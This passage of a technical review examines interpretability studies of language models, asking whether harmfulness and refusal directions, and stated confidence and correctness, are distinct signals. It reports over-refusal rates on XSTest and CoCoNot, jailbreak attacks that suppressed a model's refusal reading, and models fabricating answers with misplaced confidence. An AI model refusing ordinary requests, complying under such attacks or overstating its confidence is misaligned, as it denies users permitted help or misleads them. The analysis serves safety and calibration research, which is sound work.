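One construct can have different directions at different tokens. The hidden state at the end of a request reflects the request's last word, while the last template token is the same in every prompt. Zhao and colleagues examined all the template tokens and the last few tokens of the request, and only the last token of the request fit the harmfulness pattern in all the models.

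The token a direction is taken from can also affect what the direction is useful for. In Luikham's study of spontaneous deception, probes at the last prompt token had a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely above chance, but difference-in-means directions from that token steered the model best. One of them raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 45.9 out of 100.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. We would expect this if many kinds of harm lead to one response, and it fits Joad and colleagues' finding that eleven refusal directions have similar effects. But the end of the request, where the harmfulness directions are computed, may carry more information about the topic, so any direction computed there would vary more by category.

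Chua and colleagues provide a comparison without this confound. They computed a second pair of directions from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Harmful replies minus benign ones gave a harmfulness direction, and refusals minus harmful replies gave a refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosines were:

| Directions compared | Construct | Position | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
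|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the reply | Same | Different | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the reply | Same | Different | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal in the reply | Different | Same | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In Qwen, directions from the same token position are more similar than directions for the same construct. If we treat position as a method, these directions fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. The prompt directions for harmfulness and refusal have a cosine of only 0.05–0.17 in most layers, but they come from different tokens, so the low cosine may be due to position rather than a difference in construct.

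The 0.69 is even more striking because one reply direction adds the average for harmful replies and the other subtracts it. If the averages for benign replies, harmful replies and refusals were scattered independently and equally around a common point, the expected cosine would be −0.5. A cosine of 0.69 means that they lie roughly along a line, in that order.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the reply directions was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. Chua and colleagues describe the late-layer directions for different constructs as nearly perpendicular, and those for the same construct as aligned across positions. The case for separate directions is therefore stronger in Llama than in Qwen.

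*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares refusal with moral judgement, which is related to harm but broader. Both directions come from the same template token, just before the reply. The refusal direction separates refused from accepted requests, and the moral judgement direction separates approving from disapproving verdicts.

| Model | Cosine | Participation ratio at that token | Typical random cosine (1/√PR) |
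|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 14.7 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 10.2 | 0.31 |

The low cosines rule out a strong alignment between refusal and moral judgement in OLMo and Llama, but they don't show active separation, which is how Reblitz-Richardson interprets them. With so few effective dimensions, the cosine between random directions would fall within 0.10 of zero about 30% of the time in OLMo, and within 0.08 about 20% of the time in Llama.

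Harmfulness and refusal may be best measured at different layers as well as different tokens. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were easiest to separate at layer 9, while the change in the hidden state that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two directions did not exceed 0.10 at any layer.

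A crossed design at a single token position would separate refusal and the judgement of harm from each other and from the effect of position. A researcher could compute a harmfulness direction from requests the model refuses, half of them harmful and half harmless, and a refusal direction from harmful requests, half of them refused and half answered.

### Training a model to couple the two

Chua and colleagues wanted to make models refuse more reliably when they recognize harm. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is:

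L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The penalty is zero once both cosines reach the target m. For a harmless request, it is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages positive values of either cosine. Similar penalties apply to the reply. Two other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its original predictions on harmless ones.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on CoCoNot |
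|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Coupling | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coupling | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The last two columns measure unnecessary refusals. Coupling made attacks much less successful without the increase in unnecessary refusals that ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused. But ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that preserves predictions on harmless requests, which may explain much of the difference.

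These results are impressive in practice, but they are weaker evidence about whether harm and refusal are separate. Each part of the penalty depends on only one direction, so the penalty doesn't require refusal to depend on recognizing harm. The training raises both readings on harmful requests, which strengthens the correlation between them. Training with only the harmfulness penalty or only the refusal penalty would help show whether the combination matters.

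The readings before training are more relevant. At layer 27 of Llama, one kind of successful attack lowered the refusal reading and left the harmfulness reading high, while another kind did the reverse. This pattern resembles a double dissociation, except that the model complied under both attacks, even when its refusal reading was high. Under both attacks, the refusal reading was also high while the model wrote harmful replies. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signal comes too late to change the response. Another possibility is that the refusal direction partly tracks harm, which would fit the cosine of 0.69 in Qwen.

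### Knowing and refusing to answer

A similar question arises when a model should refuse because it doesn't know the answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

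Galeone and colleagues built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the model's unembedding vectors. The detection direction was the average vector for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction contrasted words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.12–0.20 across four models. They interpret this small positive value as a consistent sign of the gap between knowing and acting.

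The word lists may explain much of it. The detection direction uses five words on each side and the refusal direction four. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the expected cosine would be:

cosine = (1 + 1 − 1)/20 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

This would also help explain why the cosine was almost the same before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200).

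The steering results are better evidence of a gap between detecting invented things and refusing. The difference-in-means direction between questions about invented and real things also separated them with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. The refusal direction detected invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

Galeone and colleagues describe Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B as a double dissociation, because Gemma detects invented things without refusing, while Llama refuses even though its detection and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. But Llama refuses questions about invented things and answers those about real ones, so its refusals must depend on information about which things are real. A double dissociation would instead require a model that refuses appropriately without being able to tell real things from invented ones.

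Refusals for lack of knowledge may also differ internally from refusals for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that steering along a direction for either kind generally increased refusals, and that the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

### How much of a double dissociation is there?

If a judgement of harm helps to cause refusal, changing the judgement should also change refusal, but changing refusal directly should not change the judgement. We would then expect only a single dissociation, even if the two signals are distinct.

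Reblitz-Richardson found evidence of such a causal link in OLMo-3. The experiment replaced parts of a request's hidden state with the corresponding parts from a matched request. Replacing the component along a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as replacing a larger subspace of moral content, but moral judgement kept changing as the subspace grew. Ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but barely changed performance on moral judgement (0.73 and 0.75). We would expect this dissociation from a causal chain. In Llama, however, refusal depended on broader moral content.

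The reverse dissociation would require changing the judgement of harm without changing refusal. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, claim to have found both halves. They disabled the attention heads most important for refusal and trained a probe to separate harmful from benign requests in the remaining activity. They then steered along the probe's direction on 100 ambiguous requests:

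| Model | Requests interpreted as malicious | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Only Llama's behaviour fits the claim that refusal and the judgement of harm are separate. Llama usually answered the malicious interpretation and added a warning. In Mistral and Qwen, a malicious interpretation nearly always came with a refusal, as we would expect if the judgement of harm causes refusal.

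The results of the reply-inversion task are stronger evidence for two signals because they form a reversed association. Steering towards harmfulness increases both refusals of ordinary requests and "Certainly" answers. Steering towards refusal also increases refusals, but on harmful requests it changes "Certainly" to "No". A single signal with a monotonic effect on each rate can't produce this pattern, provided the effect is the same for harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the two directions do different things, but the refusal direction's effect could still come from promoting words such as "No".

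## Are confidence and correctness separate?

Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. One possible reason is that the hidden states contain a good estimate of whether the model will be right, but the model doesn't use it when stating its confidence. To test this, researchers have to separate several quantities that are all called confidence.

### What "confidence" can mean

- **Accuracy** is the chance that the answer is right. Researchers estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the correct answers.
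- **Token probability** is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer.
- **Stated confidence** is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Commitment** is the model's readiness to stand by its answer when it could withhold it or change it.

A popular misconception can have a high token probability and a low chance of being right. An instruction to be cautious can lower a model's stated confidence without changing its answer. When mistakes would have serious consequences, a model may also withhold an answer that is probably right.

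Accuracy differs from the other three because it depends on the world as well as on the model. A direction can track accuracy only through something inside the model that tends to accompany right answers, such as familiarity with the subject.

### Three kinds of prompt

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses three prompts to separate accuracy from stated confidence. The correctness prompt asks only for an answer. The confidence prompt asks the model to rate its chance of solving a problem from 0 to 100, but not to solve it. The joint prompt asks for a rating first and then a solution. The paper tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but its probe results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning.

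To measure accuracy, they sampled 50 answers to each question. They then trained a probe to predict that accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the correctness prompt. The probe used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the state's entries while penalizing large weights. At layer 21, its predictions correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. The model hadn't written anything yet, so the probe predicts how well the model will do on a question, not whether a particular answer is right.

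A second ridge probe predicted stated confidence from the confidence prompt. On test questions, it explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence, while the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy.

For steering, Miao and Ungar needed the same question to produce both high and low ratings. They wrote 11 versions of the confidence prompt, most with an added note. One told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and another told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, and then averaged the differences over all questions. Adding the resulting vector changed the average stated confidence on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

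| Model | Strongest push down | No steering | Strongest push up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

A vector built only from MATH also changed confidence on three other datasets, though its effect in Qwen was much smaller. The strongest interventions added a vector three quarters as long as an average hidden state, and the published tables include no random vectors for comparison. Still, general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect, because pushing in one direction raised confidence and pushing in the other lowered it.

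It is less clear what the vector represents. The notes caused much of the variation in confidence, so the vector may represent an instruction to be cautious. Comparing states within each question also removes anything constant for that question, including its difficulty. The vector could therefore be only weakly related to accuracy even if the model's ordinary ratings depended heavily on difficulty.

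### Three cosines for one pair of constructs

Miao and Ungar report three very different cosines between accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Directions | Prompt | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe weights | Correctness prompt for accuracy, confidence prompt for confidence | Below 0.04 at every layer |
| Differences in means | Confidence prompt for both | Up to +0.26 (layer 21) |
| Differences in means | Joint prompt for both | Down to −0.63 (layer 15) |

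They base their claim that the two signals are nearly orthogonal mainly on the first row. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B as having 28 layers and 3,584 dimensions. Cosines between random vectors with that many dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.0167, so 0.04 is only 2.4 standard deviations from zero. If the layers were independent, the cosines between random vectors would stay within 0.04 of zero at all 28 layers about 60% of the time. The first cosine is therefore what we would expect from two random vectors, so it adds little evidence that the constructs are separate. The other two cosines are about 16 and 38 standard deviations from zero.

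The first two rows differ in both estimator and prompt. Ridge weights and differences in means can point in quite different directions for the same concept, and the first row also compares states from two different prompts. Two accuracy probes, one from each prompt, might also have a cosine near zero, but Miao and Ungar don't report that comparison.

The paper attributes the reversal in the third row to "reasoning contamination", in which solving a problem disrupts the representation of confidence. But the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the paper describes taking hidden states from the end of the prompt throughout. If so, the model hadn't started solving the problem, so the reasoning couldn't have changed those hidden states, though the instruction to solve it might have.

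A simpler explanation is that confidence and accuracy were correlated differently under the two prompts. Let c be 1 for confident examples and −1 for unconfident ones, and let a be 1 for high accuracy and −1 for low accuracy. Suppose both values of each are equally common, c and a have a correlation of ρ, and the hidden state is cu + av, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Among confident examples a averages ρ, and among unconfident ones −ρ. The differences in means are therefore:

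confidence: 2(u + ρv)
accuracy: 2(ρu + v)

cosine = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

A correlation of 0.13 gives a cosine of +0.26, and a correlation of −0.355 gives −0.63. A ridge probe with a very small penalty would recover u and v, with a cosine of zero in both cases. All three published cosines could come from the same two perpendicular signals if only the mix of examples changed. Miao and Ungar suggest that the joint prompt inflates confidence on the questions the model finds hardest, which would make the correlation negative. Recomputing the cosines with equal numbers of all four combinations of confidence and correctness would test whether the mix of examples explains the published values.

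### What the subspace analyses add

Two perpendicular probes can still belong to overlapping subspaces. To check for this, Miao and Ungar reduced the hidden states to 200 dimensions and found ten directions for each construct by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction. The average principal angle between the two subspaces was 76.0–79.6 degrees, depending on the layer. The average for random subspaces was 79.1 degrees, so this result, like the first cosine, is close to chance.

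The subspaces seem to overlap somewhat at layer 3, where the smallest principal angle between them fell to 56.8 degrees. By a standard approximation, the smallest angle between random subspaces of this size is about 67 degrees and rarely below 62. Miao and Ungar, however, take the 56.8-degree angle as confirmation that the subspaces share no closely aligned directions.

Their other analyses are more useful because they compare the information in the two subspaces, not just the angles between them. One analysis looked for the weighted combination of accuracy readings that correlated most strongly with a weighted combination of confidence readings. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was 0.23–0.36. In another, removing the accuracy subspace left 96–99% of the variance that the confidence probe had explained, and removing the confidence subspace left 72–96% of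 the variance that the accuracy probe had explained. Most of the information about stated confidence is therefore not information about accuracy.

However, the accuracy directions in this analysis explained less than a third of the variance in accuracy, while the main probe explained 55%, so the analysis may have missed part of the overlap. It also removed and measured information at the same layer, so it doesn't show whether later layers combine the two signals.

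### Does stated confidence follow accuracy?

Behaviour provides better evidence of a separation, although a large gap between stated confidence and accuracy doesn't require two signals. On MATH, the average gap, known as the expected calibration error, was 14.9 points in Llama, 35.1 in Mistral and 36.0 in Qwen. A model that had a perfect estimate of its accuracy but always added 35 points when stating its confidence would also have a calibration error of 35.

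If stated confidence fails to rank right answers above wrong ones, that is stronger evidence that the two are separate, because adding a constant to every confidence wouldn't change the ranking. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 200 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.564, whereas a probe on the hidden states reached 0.848 on held-out questions. Some of this gap may come from rounding, since a model that states only a few different values can't rank answers finely. But the hidden states clearly contain information about accuracy that is missing from the stated numbers.

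Miao and Ungar used steering to supply the missing information. For each question, they took the accuracy probe's prediction as a target and chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number. This lowered the calibration error to 3.7 in Llama, 3.3 in Mistral and 10.7 in Qwen. The method is useful in practice, but it would work whether or not the two signals normally interact, because the researchers themselves use the accuracy prediction to adjust the model's stated confidence.

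The steering results don't establish independence either. In the main experiments the model only stated its confidence, so steering couldn't affect its answers. When Miao and Ungar steered under the joint prompt, accuracy fell, and it fell more when steering changed stated confidence more. This counts against full independence. Such large pushes might damage reasoning in general, but testing that would require a comparison with random vectors. Miao and Ungar also don't publish figures for the decline.

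They also didn't steer along the accuracy direction. They argue that the model fails to use its accuracy signal when it states its confidence. If so, raising or lowering that signal should leave stated confidence unchanged.

### Standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence is more closely related to commitment than to correctness. A model answered a question, then in a separate prompt rated its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It was then given the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain with "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention this later choice.

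The table covers four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, each on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 (median +0.13) |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 (median +0.02) |

Stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same was true in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, with a median gap of 0.16.

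Kumaran recognized that one signal could produce this gap. If a model abstains whenever its estimate of being right falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly and correctness imperfectly. He therefore subtracted the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't predict still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

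In the account that Kumaran argues against, stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model uses the same estimate to decide whether to abstain. The remainder would then be pure noise but would still predict abstention, whereas Kumaran argues that it would predict neither abstention nor correctness. If the evidence and the noise vary equally and the model abstains half the time, the noise alone would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. The result shows that stated confidence and abstention share something unrelated to correctness, which could be a distinct readiness to commit or the error in a single estimate that the model uses for both.

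The hidden states show a similar gap. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models represent their confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B at the token just after the answer. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine between the probes' weights was −0.01, which again adds little evidence, especially since the weaker probe may be mostly noise. Difference-in-means directions for stated confidence and token probability had cosines of 0.35–0.48 in the same model and about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B.

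Kumaran then took these two Gemma 4 directions, removed from each the component along the other, and steered with the remainders. Both remainders changed how often the model abstained, so both kinds of confidence appear to influence whether it abstains. The model had already chosen its answer, so the experiment couldn't test for an effect on accuracy.

An earlier experiment did allow the answer to change. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B while it chose between four answers and an option to abstain. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence, while accuracy among the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

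Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model answered harder questions that it had previously skipped. Scoring its preferred answer to every question, including those where it abstained, would avoid this problem. The steering vector also came from trials that differed in how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so it may represent the choice to abstain as much as confidence.

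Commitment and stated confidence may also be separate. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the effects of steering along a direction for each. Steering along the commitment direction changed stated confidence, measured from 0 to 9, by less than 1 point on average, whatever the starting value. Steering along the confidence direction usually changed it by more than 2 points, except when it started too close to the top of the scale to rise that far.

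### Four signals in one conversation

Tran also followed what happened to several signals when the user replied. The probe was trained on whether first answers were correct and then frozen. A further measure, P(True), was the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The table gives the average changes after the user's second message, with all signals on a scale from 0 to 1:

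| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token probability | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Supplies the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell. When the user suggested a wrong answer, stated confidence became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73), while token probability became worse (its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63). The AUROC of P(True) stayed at about 0.86.

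The frozen probe behaved as though it tracked commitment. When the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's score rose by 0.32 on held-out questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Correctness may have been correlated with whatever makes a model keep an answer in the first answers, which would be another case of aliasing. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed no comparable rise. But the result held on new questions in only one other model, Llama-3-8B, and not in four others.

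Tran concludes that the signals can't all estimate one underlying confidence. They clearly aren't interchangeable, but they may still share a component. Each could combine a common estimate with a separate influence. Repetition, for example, makes an answer's words more probable. On first answers, token probability, the probe and P(True) all had an AUROC of about 0.85.

### Crossing confidence with correctness

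None of these studies varied confidence and correctness independently and then steered along both directions. A researcher could start with questions that a model gets right about half the time, so that the same question produces both right and wrong answers, and then select equal numbers of confident and unconfident answers, with half of each group right. Differences in confidence should arise without the researcher instructing the model to be cautious or bold.

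Both directions should come from the same prompt, token and estimator. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated in this set, so a correlation between them can't be the cause of a nonzero cosine between the two differences in means.

The researcher should steer the model both up and down along each direction, from starting values that leave room for both. Each time, they should measure the model's stated confidence, the accuracy of its new answers and a behaviour that ought to depend on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, such as how often it looks up an answer before replying. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because raising that estimate wouldn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

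If the signals are separate, steering along the confidence direction should change the confidence the model states for right and wrong answers alike, without changing its accuracy or how often it looks things up. Steering along the correctness direction should change how often it looks things up but not the confidence it states. Random vectors of the same length should have neither effect.
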